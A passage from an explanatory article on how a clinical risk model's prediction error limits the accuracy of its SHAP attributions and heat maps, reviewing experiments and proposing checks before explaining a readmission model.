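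A second model can have the same score and rank the inputs in the wrong order. Suppose the average risk is 20%. Many prior admissions raise a patient's true risk by 8 points and few lower it by 8, while low haemoglobin raises it by 6 points and normal haemoglobin lowers it by 6. The inputs are again unrelated, and each splits the patients in half, so the four possible risks are 34%, 22%, 18% and 6%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The second model gives admissions only 4 points and haemoglobin 9. The squares of its errors, 4 and 3 points, sum to 25, the same as for the halved model.

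The table shows what each model's chart would contain for a patient with many admissions and low haemoglobin, whose true risk is 34%.

| Model | Brier score | AUC | Predicted risk | Prior admissions | Low haemoglobin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.1500 | 0.67 | 34% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Every deviation halved | 0.1525 | 0.67 | 27% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Order reversed | 0.1525 | 0.66 | 33% | 4 points | 9 points |
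| 10 points too high for everyone | 0.1600 | 0.67 | 44% | 8 points | 6 points |
| 20% for everyone | 0.1600 | 0.50 | 20% | 0 points | 0 points |

The last two models have the same Brier score, but one has a perfect attribution chart and the other has an empty one. The reversed model comes within a point of this patient's true risk, closer than any other imperfect model in the table, yet only its chart puts the inputs in the wrong order. A hospital manager who used that chart to choose a target for a discharge programme would pick haemoglobin over the factors behind repeated admissions.

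The AUC is little help in distinguishing good attributions from bad ones here. It falls only from 0.67 to 0.66 when the order reverses, and published readmission models commonly differ by more than that. No model could exceed 0.67 in this population. An AUC in the range of most readmission studies is compatible with either perfect or badly wrong attributions.

Stretching the halved model's predictions back to their proper range would also correct its chart. Shifting or stretching the reversed model's predictions wouldn't correct that model, because haemoglobin would still have the larger value after multiplying 4 and 9 by the same positive number.

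### What the average leaves open for one patient

The Brier score limits the average error over all patients, but a doctor looks at one patient's chart. The limit on the average still restricts how many patients can have very wrong charts. If the average squared total error is at most 0.002, no more than a fifth of patients can have a total error of 10 points or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.002 even if every other patient had no error. For the model that scores 0.158, the share is at most four fifths.

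The Brier score doesn't show which patients are in that fifth. They may well be unusual patients, for whom the developers had little data, but that doesn't follow from the derivation. Even if the doctor knew the model's excess error exactly, she couldn't use the limit to justify writing "plus or minus 3" beside any number on the chart.

### Why the average limit fails for interventional values

Most SHAP charts use interventional rather than conditional values. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) note in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the most widely used open-source packages compute the interventional version. The two versions coincide when the inputs are independent, so the average limit covers both. If the inputs are correlated, a model with no excess error can still have badly wrong interventional attributions.

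This invented example adapts one by Miroshnikov and colleagues. Two models use the same two yes/no inputs: whether the patient was admitted in the past year, and whether they spent more than 10 days in hospital in that year. Half the patients had no admission, a quarter were admitted for a short stay, and a quarter were admitted for a long stay. Both models predict the true risk exactly for all of these patients. Nobody can have a long stay without an admission, so no real patient can test the models' predictions for that combination. One model predicts a 10% risk for it, and the other predicts 90%.

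For a patient with an admission and a long stay, the software can reveal either feature first. If it reveals the long stay first, it fills in the admission from patients in general, half of whom had none. Half of the mixed records then combine a long stay with no admission, which is impossible, and the second model's average prediction is 40 points higher than the first's. If it reveals the admission first, no impossible record arises. Averaged over the two orders, the second model's chart gives the long stay 20 points more than the first's, and the admission 20 points less. Conditional values would give the two models identical charts, because the models make the same predictions for every possible patient.

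Impossible records are only the extreme case. For a linear model, Chen and colleagues give an input's interventional attribution as its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. When two inputs rise and fall together, as when the records contain the same test twice, errors in their coefficients can largely cancel in the predictions, but each error still appears in full in that input's attribution. Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that when inputs are strongly dependent, the ratio of interventional attribution error to prediction error can grow without limit.

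They also measured it in a simulation with three inputs, two of them nearly identical, and an outcome whose true formula ignored one of those two. They trained five XGBoost models on versions of the data with different amounts of noise in the inputs. All five were accurate, with typical errors of 4% to 5% of the size of the true function. The typical error in the interventional attributions ranged from about 5% to about 50% of that size for the two nearly identical inputs, but stayed at 3% or less for the third.

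Treating the two similar inputs as a single player, with one joint attribution, reduced the error for the pair to between 2% and just over 3%, which was less than the models' own prediction errors. The resulting chart is less detailed because it no longer shows each input's separate contribution. That may be acceptable for many hospital records, where some inputs, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit, measure almost the same thing.

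An average limit can still hold for interventional values if mixed records are not too unusual. Whitehouse and colleagues state the condition as a bound on a density ratio, which compares how common a combination of inputs is among mixed records and among real ones. Suppose a combination accounts for 0.5% of patients but 5% of mixed records. A prediction error on that combination counts ten times as much in the average over mixed records as in the Brier score. If the ratio never exceeds ten, the average squared error on mixed records is at most ten times the excess Brier score. In the example with the long stay, the ratio is infinite, so this limit does not apply.

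Conditional values restore the limit without any such condition, but they are difficult to estimate. Lin and colleagues also found that conditional values are less sensitive to changes in the model but can be more sensitive to small changes in a patient's data. If a patient's haemoglobin changes slightly, the set of similar patients also changes, abruptly in some data sets.

### Estimating the true attributions directly

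A few statisticians have tried to estimate the attributions of the true risk, or of its equivalent for other outcomes. Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle (2022), in *Shapley Curves*, define the population Shapley curve, which gives an input's conditional Shapley value at every combination of inputs. The curve depends only on the true average outcome for each combination and on how the inputs vary together, so it is the same whichever model is used.

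Users of SHAP can easily confuse two kinds of uncertainty. Computational uncertainty comes from sampling only some of the orders in which the inputs could be revealed, and more computing time reduces it. Estimation uncertainty comes from learning the model from a limited number of patients, so it remains even if every order is evaluated.

Miftachov and colleagues analyse two ways to estimate the curves. An analyst can fit a separate model for every subset of the inputs, or fit one model to all the inputs and average out the missing ones, which is closer to what SHAP software does. With the smoothing method they study, both estimates approach the true curves at the best rate any method could guarantee. The single model has a larger systematic error, because the smoothing that suits a model of all the inputs is too much for the simpler averages. They also construct confidence intervals for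 the curves by resampling.

Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the average size of an input's attributions across patients, using interventional values of the true function. They show that averaging attributions computed from a fitted model carries over the model's error as a bias. This makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid unless the model's error shrinks faster than the random error of the average as the data grow. That random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. The error of flexible models generally shrinks more slowly.

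They estimate the bias from the differences between actual outcomes and predictions, then subtract it. With this correction, the errors of the fitted parts need only shrink faster than roughly 1/*n*<sup>1/4</sup>, where *n* is the number of patients. At that rate, halving an error takes 16 times as many patients. This requirement is far more realistic, but the method still needs a reasonably good model and has to handle unusual mixed records. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops an estimator for the conditional version. Clinical papers do not routinely use any of these methods in their charts.

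Excess error also limits the accuracy of other importance measures. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) study measures of an input's importance to the whole model that compare prediction errors, such as how much worse the predictions become when the developer leaves the input out. They show that when flexible models learn slowly, most of the error in such a measure comes from the model's excess error. The rest is sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow.

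Paillard and colleagues then ask whether a researcher with several models should average their importance scores or average their predictions and explain the result. If one model is 6 points too high for a patient and another is 6 points too low, the averaged prediction is correct, but the average of the two models' squared errors is still 36. Averaging the predictions can therefore lower the excess error, which averaging the importance scores leaves in place. Their experiments, which include protein measurements from the large UK Biobank health study, support averaging the predictions.

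Averaging several models' Shapley attributions for an individual prediction gives the same result as computing attributions for their averaged prediction, because Shapley values are linear. This holds provided that the software fills in missing inputs the same way for each model. If a hospital averages the attributions but shows doctors only one model's prediction, the explanation benefits from averaging but the risk estimate beside it does not.

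## Experiments on accuracy and the quality of explanations

The limits on attribution error describe the worst effect prediction error can have, while experiments can test its usual effect. Researchers need something to check explanations against, but nobody knows the true attributions for real patients. Some have written their own formulas or drawn lesions on brain scans so that the right answer is known. Others have treated the most frequent answer as the truth, or checked explanations only against the model itself. Explanations generally improve with accuracy when they are compared with a known formula or known lesions, but their quality barely changes with accuracy when they are compared with the model.

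### Simulated data with a known formula

Wang and colleagues, who found that many business papers read SHAP values as facts about the data, also tested how often such readings would be right. They simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each. In each data set, a formula with random coefficients computed the outcome from plain inputs, squared inputs and products of two inputs. They varied the number of inputs, the correlation between them, the number of squared terms and the number of products, using every combination of three levels of each.

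Direction alignment measures how often an explanation gets the direction of an effect right. For SHAP, the researchers change one input of one case by a small step and check whether that input's attribution and the true outcome move in the same direction. The score is the share of checks in which the two directions match, so guessing would score about 0.5.

Strength alignment measures whether the inputs are in the right order of importance. The researchers rank the inputs by the average size of their attributions, once for the model and once for the true formula, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

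$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{j}\delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the number of inputs and δ<sub>*j*</sub> is the difference between input *j*'s two ranks. Identical orders score 1, unrelated orders about 0 and opposite orders −1. In an invented example, the true order for the readmission model is prior admissions, length of stay, haemoglobin, age, medications, and the chart's order is haemoglobin, prior admissions, age, length of stay, medications. The squared differences sum to 10, so the score is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. A strength score of 0.5 means that the order is partly right, whereas a direction score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

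For the best model on each data set, both scores were high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on the worst data sets, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5. Correlation between inputs lowered the scores most, while squared terms and products had less effect.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained more models on each data set, varying their settings and the amount of training data. They continued until they had three models in each of four bands of accuracy (the share of cases classified correctly), from 0.70–0.75 to 0.85–0.90. Accuracy was most clearly linked to direction alignment, which for SHAP rose by an average of 0.104 with each 0.05 step up in accuracy. Over the three steps from the lowest band to the highest, the gain totals about 0.31, more than half the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

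Some explanations were wrong even when the models were accurate. Averaging SHAP values over the ten best models improved the directions, and averaging LIME over several random runs improved both scores, but the explanations for some data sets remained badly wrong. Agreement among equally accurate models was a better guide than accuracy to which explanations were right.

Hospitals could not adopt these accuracy bands as thresholds, because the simulation varied only the models' excess error and kept the irreducible error, the noise in the outcome, fixed. A model with an accuracy of 0.72 was poor because it fell well short of what was possible with those inputs. The results support requiring high accuracy if "high" means close to the best possible, but they don't show that a model of a hard-to-predict outcome must have wrong attributions.

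Molnar and colleagues also kept the noise fixed when they used three models of a known formula to show how underfitting and overfitting distort partial dependence curves. With only one formula and three models, their work is an illustration rather than a test. But they make a practical point that the averages above can obscure. An explanation method will produce a seemingly meaningful description of any model, and the reader cannot tell from that description that the model fits badly.

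### Physics equations without noise

Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, generated noise-free data from 100 physics equations and fitted ten kinds of model, from linear regression to neural networks. Two of them, ITEA and Operon, were symbolic regression programs, which search for a formula that fits the data. Without noise, a perfect model would make no errors, so all prediction error was excess error.

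Aldeia and de França applied each explanation method to the fitted model and to the true equation, and compared the two lists of attributions. One measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For explanations of single predictions, almost every combination of model and method scored close to 1. They concluded that even an inaccurate model can at least indicate whether an input raises or lowers the outcome. The sizes of the attributions depended more on the model. The symbolic regression programs, which predicted best, also had the most accurate attributions with every method except LIME.

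Cosine similarity is a lenient measure for explanations of a whole model, though. These explanations are lists of average sizes, which cannot be negative, and two lists of positive numbers tend to point in similar directions. If three inputs have true importances of 1, 2 and 3, an explanation that reverses them to 3, 2 and 1 still scores 10/14 ≈ 0.71. The researchers included a method that ranked inputs at random, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.90, so a score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks.

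Four harder problems, which the researchers added from outside the physics set, were more revealing. The table gives the SHAP results for single predictions.

| Problem | Did the programs predict well? | Cosine similarity, ITEA | Cosine similarity, Operon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korns-11 | No | −0.48 | 0.07 |
| Korns-12 | No | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Vladislavleva-4 | No | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Pagie-1 | Yes | −0.61 | 1.00 |

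In Korns-11, only one of the five inputs affects the outcome, through a rapidly oscillating cosine. A typical ITEA formula used all five. For some cases, a different explanation method, which uses the slope of the formula, gave the true input no importance and gave one or two irrelevant inputs a lot. We would expect this failure from the argument against explaining poor models.

The other two problems don't fit that pattern. The programs predicted Vladislavleva-4 badly, but their attributions mostly pointed the right way. On Pagie-1, ITEA's predictions were almost perfect, but its attributions mostly pointed the wrong way. Aldeia and de França suggest that a formula can match the test data without behaving exactly like the true one. Four problems can't establish how often this happens, but they show that good predictions don't always come with good attributions.

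### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Medical images allow a more realistic test, because researchers can add the features that determine the correct class. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added to each image. The lesions in an image were either all round or all irregular, and a neural network had to classify the image by their shape. Since the lesions were the only difference between the classes, a good heat map should mark them.

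The score was the share of a heat map's N most intense pixels that lay inside the lesions, where N was the number of pixels the lesions covered. For example, if the lesions covered 1,000 pixels and 700 of the 1,000 most intense pixels lay inside them, the score would be 0.7.

The networks had first learned either to recognise everyday objects in photographs or to tell men's brain scans from women's. The researchers then retrained them on the lesions, varying how much of each network they retrained from one part to the whole. All but the least retrained networks classified more than 90% of images correctly. The more accurate networks had better-scoring heat maps, a correlation that Oliveira and colleagues call strong.

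Networks first trained on photographs were more accurate than those first trained on brain scans, but among equally accurate networks, those first trained on brain scans had better heat maps. A hospital that chose between the two types on accuracy alone could end up with worse explanations.

The main comparison used only images that every network had classified correctly. Individual heat maps still ranged from very good to very poor, even for highly accurate networks. A correct prediction by an accurate model therefore did not guarantee a correct explanation for that patient.

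The study used a single network design and a simple task. A low score could mean either that the heat map misdescribes the network or that the network really uses pixels outside the lesions as suppressors, for instance to judge how bright the surrounding tissue is.

### Plausible heat maps and correct predictions

A radiologist looking at a heat map usually wants to know whether that particular prediction is right. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a plausible map is a sign of a correct prediction. They trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, a second US hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 predictions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs.

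The networks ranked patients well, with average AUCs between 0.80 and 0.89 across the sites. But when they flagged a finding, they were wrong 47% to 66% of the time, so a way to spot wrong flags would have been useful. The researchers measured a heat map's plausibility by how concentrated it was on the chest, relative to a map spread evenly over the image. They then calculated how often a random correct flag had a more plausible map than a random wrong one, where 0.5 means plausibility is uninformative. For comparison, they did the same with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for a flag.

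| Network and site | Plausibility of the heat map | Confidence of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer, training hospital | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Convolutional network, Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Plausibility was somewhat informative for the convolutional network in Hanoi, but much of that was due to which findings the network flagged there and how often each was wrong. Within a single finding, plausibility was close to uninformative. Adding plausibility to a detector based on confidence never improved the score by more than 0.011. In Hanoi it made the detector worse, because more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi.

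In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would lower that share to 42%, compared with 50% if a hospital kept the half with the most plausible maps.

Chapagai and colleagues used a coarse measure of plausibility. Nearly all of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps were concentrated on the chest, whether the flag was right or wrong, but such a map can easily highlight the wrong part of a lung. A finer measure might be better at telling right flags from wrong ones. The study also didn't compare more accurate models with less accurate ones, so it doesn't contradict the correlation in the brain scans. It suggests that doctors cannot make up for a model's errors by judging how plausible a heat map looks.

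### Stability on real data

Researchers using ordinary records cannot build in a known correct explanation to check against. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, used an early substitute. They took 25 real data sets, several of them medical, and set aside 30% of each for testing. They trained models on smaller and smaller shares of the rest to make the models less accurate. At each size, they drew 200 random samples, trained a model on each and recorded how it ranked the inputs.

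Liu and Udell used two scores. One is the share of the 200 runs that give the most common top three inputs. The other measures how much the top ten inputs change from run to run, with changes near the top counting most. They grouped the results by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. On average, both scores were higher in the high group (F1 of 0.80 and above) than in the low group (0.50 to 0.65).

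The best method depended on accuracy. SHAP applied to XGBoost was the most stable at low accuracy. At high accuracy, the coefficients of a logistic regression did best for rankings that describe a whole model. Liu and Udell conclude that when several models predict well, a simpler one may be the better source of explanations.

A stable ranking is weak evidence that the ranking is correct. The researchers correctly argue that a random run cannot match the true top three more often than it matches the most common top three. But this only sets an upper limit on how often runs are right, and that limit can rise even if the true ranking rarely or never appears. A readmission model that always left out help at home would produce the same incomplete ranking every time.

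Shrinking the training set also makes the models predict worse and their rankings of inputs vary more, because each model depends on fewer patients. The experiment therefore can't separate an effect of accuracy from an effect of sample size. Resampling alone can change the rankings considerably. An appendix to *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) illustrates this with data from Framingham, a long-running heart study. The researchers trained an ensemble of models on resampled versions of the same records. The two blood pressure readings were the most important inputs in one model but ranked at the bottom in some others.

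### Faithfulness to the model

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) asked whether explanations describe accurate models more faithfully. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 real data sets, then grouped the models by F1 score into bands of five percentage points, from 50% to 100%. From each data set they selected up to five cases per class that all three models had classified correctly, and up to five that all three had misclassified.

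They explained every case with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values for any kind of model by fitting a linear formula to the model's predictions on altered records. Feature ablation replaces one input at a time with its average and measures how much the prediction changes.

The main faithfulness score also alters inputs, and it checks whether those with large attributions move the prediction most. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. A second score, selectivity, removes inputs in order of importance and is lower when the prediction collapses sooner, so lower is better. The table gives the averages for correctly classified cases in six of the ten bands. (The paper reverses the sign of the faithfulness score.)

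| F1 band | Faithfulness, Kernel SHAP | Faithfulness, LIME | Faithfulness, feature ablation | Selectivity, Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55% | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 60–65% | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 70–75% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 80–85% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 90–95% | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 95–100% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.29 |

Kernel SHAP's faithfulness in the top band was half that in the bottom band. LIME's was low throughout but rose slightly. Feature ablation scored well in every band, probably because the explanation and the test do almost the same thing. Kernel SHAP's score depended little on whether a prediction was correct. In the bottom band, it was 0.57 for correct predictions and 0.53 for wrong ones.

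Wang and colleagues compared better and worse models of the same data, but the models in Pereira's top and bottom bands mostly come from different data sets, so the difference between the bands does not show that accuracy makes SHAP less faithful. The data sets with accurate models tended to have more inputs, and Pereira and colleagues consider the complexity of the data a likelier explanation than accuracy.

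Some of the decline may be sampling error, because they ran Kernel SHAP with 200 altered records for every explanation, regardless of the number of inputs. Their measure of how widely each explanation spreads importance cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of inputs. It averaged 5.2 for wrongly classified cases in the top band, so at least one data set must have had about 185 inputs or more. Two hundred records are plenty for estimating ten coefficients, but too few for 185.

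The two scores for Kernel SHAP also conflict, since selectivity was best in the top band. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the inputs named in the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the prediction falls. Suppose either prior admissions or low haemoglobin is enough for the invented readmission model to predict 38%. An explanation that names only prior admissions passes on the first measure but fails on the second, because removing either input alone leaves the prediction at 38%.

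In tests on 13 real data sets and 9 simulated designs, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that some widely used measures of faithfulness score a deliberately damaged explanation higher than an intact one. The evidence that faithfulness hardly depends on accuracy is therefore only as reliable as the measures used to produce it.

### Why the results differ

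The error in a chart, as a description of patients, has two parts. Let $\hat\phi$ be an attribution on the chart, φ(*f*) the exact Shapley value for the model and φ(*r*) the value for the true risk. Then

$$\hat\phi-\phi(r)=\bigl[\hat\phi-\phi(f)\bigr]+\bigl[\phi(f)-\phi(r)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the explanation method's error, and the second comes from the model's prediction error. Pereira and colleagues tried to measure the first. Wang and colleagues mostly measured the second when they compared SHAP rankings for the model with those for the true formula. Oliveira and colleagues measured a mixture of the two, because either error could make their heat maps miss the lesions.

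Better predictions tend to shrink the second bracket but have no particular effect on the first. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) draws a similar distinction, arguing that learning to predict well can produce meaningful attributions as a side effect, but not a match between explanation and model. The paper favours models that compute their own attributions as a step towards the prediction.

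The model's error and the explanation software's error can also offset each other. In an invented example, the true attribution for prior admissions is 8 points, the model's exact value is 12, and the chart shows 9. The chart is 3 points below the model's value but only 1 point above the true one. If developers correct the model so that its exact value is 8, and the software still understates it by 3, the chart will show 5. It will then be 3 points from the true value instead of 1, making it a worse guide to patients even though the model has improved. This may be one reason why even a strong average link between accuracy and explanation quality has many exceptions.

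None of these experiments shows whether explanations stay accurate when the outcome itself is hard to predict, as readmission seems to be. The simulations had fixed noise or none, and the artificial lesions all had the same brightness setting. In the studies of real data, nobody knows how much of the error was irreducible. A direct test would make the outcome noisier while keeping the model equally close to the true risk. The limits based on excess error imply that the attributions could stay accurate while the AUC fell. However, noisier outcomes make the true risk harder to learn from a given number of patients, so in practice a hospital model with a low AUC may well have a large excess error too.

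## Judging whether a clinical model performs well enough to explain

Clinical researchers often judge a model by its AUC. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, states that a model usually counts as good if its AUC reaches 0.7 or 0.8. Most readmission models would fall short. But an AUC can be low because the model is poor or because the recorded inputs hardly determine the outcome, and only a poor model makes the attributions wrong.

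### Why no AUC can serve as the threshold

In an invented example, the true readmission risks of a hospital's patients follow a Beta(3,12) distribution, one of a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The average risk is 3/15 = 20%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. Suppose a model predicts every patient's true risk exactly. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) shows how to calculate the model's AUC from the distribution of risk alone.

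The first step is to find how risk is distributed among patients who return and among those who don't. The height of the Beta(3,12) curve at risk *r* is proportional to *r*²(1 − *r*)¹¹. A patient with risk *r* returns with probability *r*, so multiplying by *r* gives the curve for patients who return, *r*³(1 − *r*)¹¹, which is Beta(4,12). Multiplying by 1 − *r* instead gives the curve for patients who don't return, *r*²(1 − *r*)¹², which is Beta(3,13).

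The average true risk is 4/16 = 25% among patients who return and 3/16 ≈ 19% among those who don't, so the two groups overlap heavily. The AUC is the chance that a random risk from the first group exceeds a random risk from the second:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\int_0^1 f_{3,13}(r)\left[\int_r^1 f_{4,12}(x)\,dx\right]dr\approx 0.674$$

where $f_{3,13}$ and $f_{4,12}$ are the two curves, scaled to have an area of 1. No model using these inputs can reach 0.7.

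At a second invented hospital, more detailed records separate patients better. True risks there follow a Beta(1,4) distribution, which also averages 20% but has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The highest possible AUC is 0.778. The conventional test would pass a model that scores 0.70 at this hospital, despite its excess error, but fail a perfect model at the first hospital, which scores 0.674.

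The ceiling also depends on the average risk. Stern compares risks spread evenly between 0% and 2% with risks spread evenly between 49% and 51%. The spread is the same, but a model that predicts every risk exactly has an AUC of 0.668 in the first case and 0.507 in the second.

van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients and the pitfalls of selecting an optimal* *prediction model*, simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores were exactly right. The AUC was 0.67 when risks followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and 0.93 when most lay near one extreme or the other. Researchers label values between 0.6 and 0.8 as anything from poor to good, and van Dalen finds no clear rationale for the labels.

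Calibration, which Van Dalen recommends as the main test of a risk score, is not enough to show that a model's explanations can be trusted. In the earlier invented population, prior admissions move the true risk up or down by 8 percentage points and haemoglobin moves it by 6. A model that uses only prior admissions predicts a risk of 28% or 12%, and exactly 28% and 12% of the patients in those two groups return. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its chart shows no contribution from haemoglobin.

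### What a better rival proves

The excess error limits the error in the attributions. It depends on the unknown true risk, but a hospital can still prove that a model's excess error is at least a certain size. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, start from the fact that the irreducible error is the same for every model tested on the same patients, so subtracting one model's Brier score from another's cancels the irreducible error.

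Suppose the invented readmission model scores 0.158 and a rival scores 0.151. The model's excess error is then 0.007 larger than the rival's, and since the rival's cannot be negative, the model's is at least 0.007.

Predicting 20% for every patient scores 0.160. The rival improves on that by 0.009 and the model by only 0.002, so the model has achieved at most 22% of the possible improvement. A hospital that wants to learn about its patients should explain the rival instead.

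Nakatani and Hashimoto also compared three models of 30-day readmission on real records of patients with diabetes. Of the 69,973 patients, 9.0% were readmitted within 30 days. They trained the models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining 23,325.

| Model | AUC | Brier score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.0799 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression with Lasso | 0.621 | 0.0798 | 0.88 |
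| Random forest | 0.618 | 0.0801 | 0.71 |

Testing the models on the same patients makes the comparison very precise. The 95% confidence interval for the ordinary regression's Brier score was about ±0.003, but the interval for the difference between the two regressions' scores was about ±0.00007. The ordinary regression was worse by 0.00007, which was just enough to detect.

The scores are too similar for the comparison to prove more than a very small excess error, but the calibration slopes prove that there is some. A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread about as widely as they should be, and a slope below 1 means that high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. All three slopes were below 1, with confidence intervals that excluded 1. This affects explanations too, because when a model's predictions are too extreme, the totals in its charts are too large.

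Failing to find a better model therefore does not prove that the current one is close to the true risk. All the models compared may have missed the same interaction, or been trained on too few patients to learn it. Molnar and colleagues note that the lowest possible error is unknown in most practical situations, so nobody can say in absolute terms whether a model fits as well as it could.

We can, however, estimate the irreducible error directly when many patients have identical records. Two patients with a true risk of 20% have different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is twice the irreducible error of 0.16. Half the rate of disagreement among matching patients is therefore an estimate of the irreducible error. This is feasible with a handful of yes/no inputs, but hardly any two patients match on 20 detailed inputs.

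Researchers have also tried to put limits on the best possible AUC. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) derives these limits from a range of plausible risks for each patient. In a simulation where the best AUC was 0.764, the limits always contained it, but the paper describes them as conservative rather than tight. The simulation built the ranges around the patients' true risks, which a hospital would not know.

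### A procedure for testing the model

The model must first be tested on new patients, not just on new hospital stays by patients in the training data. Nakatani and Hashimoto kept one stay per patient and obtained AUCs of about 0.62. Salim and Ibrahim used all 101,766 stays in what appears to be the same public data set and reported AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69. Repeat stays may account for part of the gap, since frequent patients are easier to identify and one patient's stays can end up in both the training and the test data.

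Most developers also try many settings and keep the best. If they choose among 200 versions by their scores on the test patients, the best score will probably be partly due to luck. Molnar and colleagues therefore call for nested resampling. An inner loop chooses the settings using only part of the data, and an outer loop tests the chosen version on patients whose data were not used to choose it. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* adds that developers should split the data before they fill in missing values, and select inputs using only the training patients.

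Padmanabhan and colleagues skipped this step when they explained a random forest for heart disease, because their paper was about explanation methods. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but their charts may partly reflect chance patterns in those 1,189 records. They say that agreement between two models' rankings is not evidence that either model predicts well for new patients.

The next step is to compare the model with simple alternatives and strong rivals on the same test patients. These results are invented.

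| Prediction method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 0.160 |
| The black-box model, retrained on shuffled outcomes | 0.161 |
| Logistic regression | 0.156 |
| The black-box model | 0.158 |
| Strongest rival | 0.151 |

A model that cannot beat the constant prediction should not be used to learn about patients. The two machine learning models of pneumonia readmission in Connecticut failed this test.

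For the shuffled comparison, developers randomly reassign the outcomes among patients and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of inputs and settings. The inputs no longer carry information about the outcomes, so the model should do no better than the constant prediction. If it does, information about the test patients has leaked into training. Shuffling does not catch an input that staff record only after a patient returns, because it breaks the link between that input and the outcome. A SHAP chart of the shuffled model also shows how long the bars can get by chance, and bars of similar length on the real chart deserve little trust.

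Simple regression is hard to outperform on hospital records. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, 2025) cites a review in which machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression across 145 comparisons at low risk of bias. The review could compare only AUCs, because 79% of the studies did not report calibration. In the invented results, the regression scored 0.156, so the black-box model's excess error must be at least 0.002. Molnar and colleagues advise starting with simple models and moving to a complex one only if the gain is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

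The strongest comparison models should be of different types from the model being judged. If that model is a tree ensemble, other versions of it are likely to miss the same patterns, so the comparison should include, for example, a neural network and a regression with interactions chosen by clinicians.

A learning curve then shows whether training on more patients would improve the model. Developers train it on larger and larger samples and test each version on the same test patients. In this invented example, the full training set has 10,000 patients.

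| Training patients | Brier score | Improvement from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 0.165 | |
| 2,500 | 0.161 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.159 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.001 |

Each doubling of the training data helps half as much as the one before. If that continues, the model will level off at about 0.157, still 0.006 worse than the rival trained on the same 10,000 patients. More data would therefore remove little of the proven excess, so the developers should change the model instead. A level curve shows only that this kind of model has reached its own limit. Flexible models usually need more data to reach theirs. Hu cites a study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many outcome events per input as logistic regression to perform stably.

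Developers should also plot predicted risks against observed frequencies. If the only fault is that the predictions are too high or too spread out, they can fix it by recalibrating the model and should then recompute the explanations. A calibration plot cannot show that the model ignores a useful input, so developers still need to compare the model with rivals.

The last step is to repeat the checks in important groups of patients and at other hospitals, where the model may fail because it relied on a shortcut. The AUC alone can mislead here too. Van Dalen points out that a mortality score may look excellent among people aged 19 to 80 but poor among those aged 70 to 80, because risks vary less in the narrower group. A lower AUC in older patients could mean that the predictions are worse or only that the highest achievable AUC is lower. Comparing the model with a constant prediction and with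 competing models within that group helps to distinguish the two.

### Rare patients and single patients

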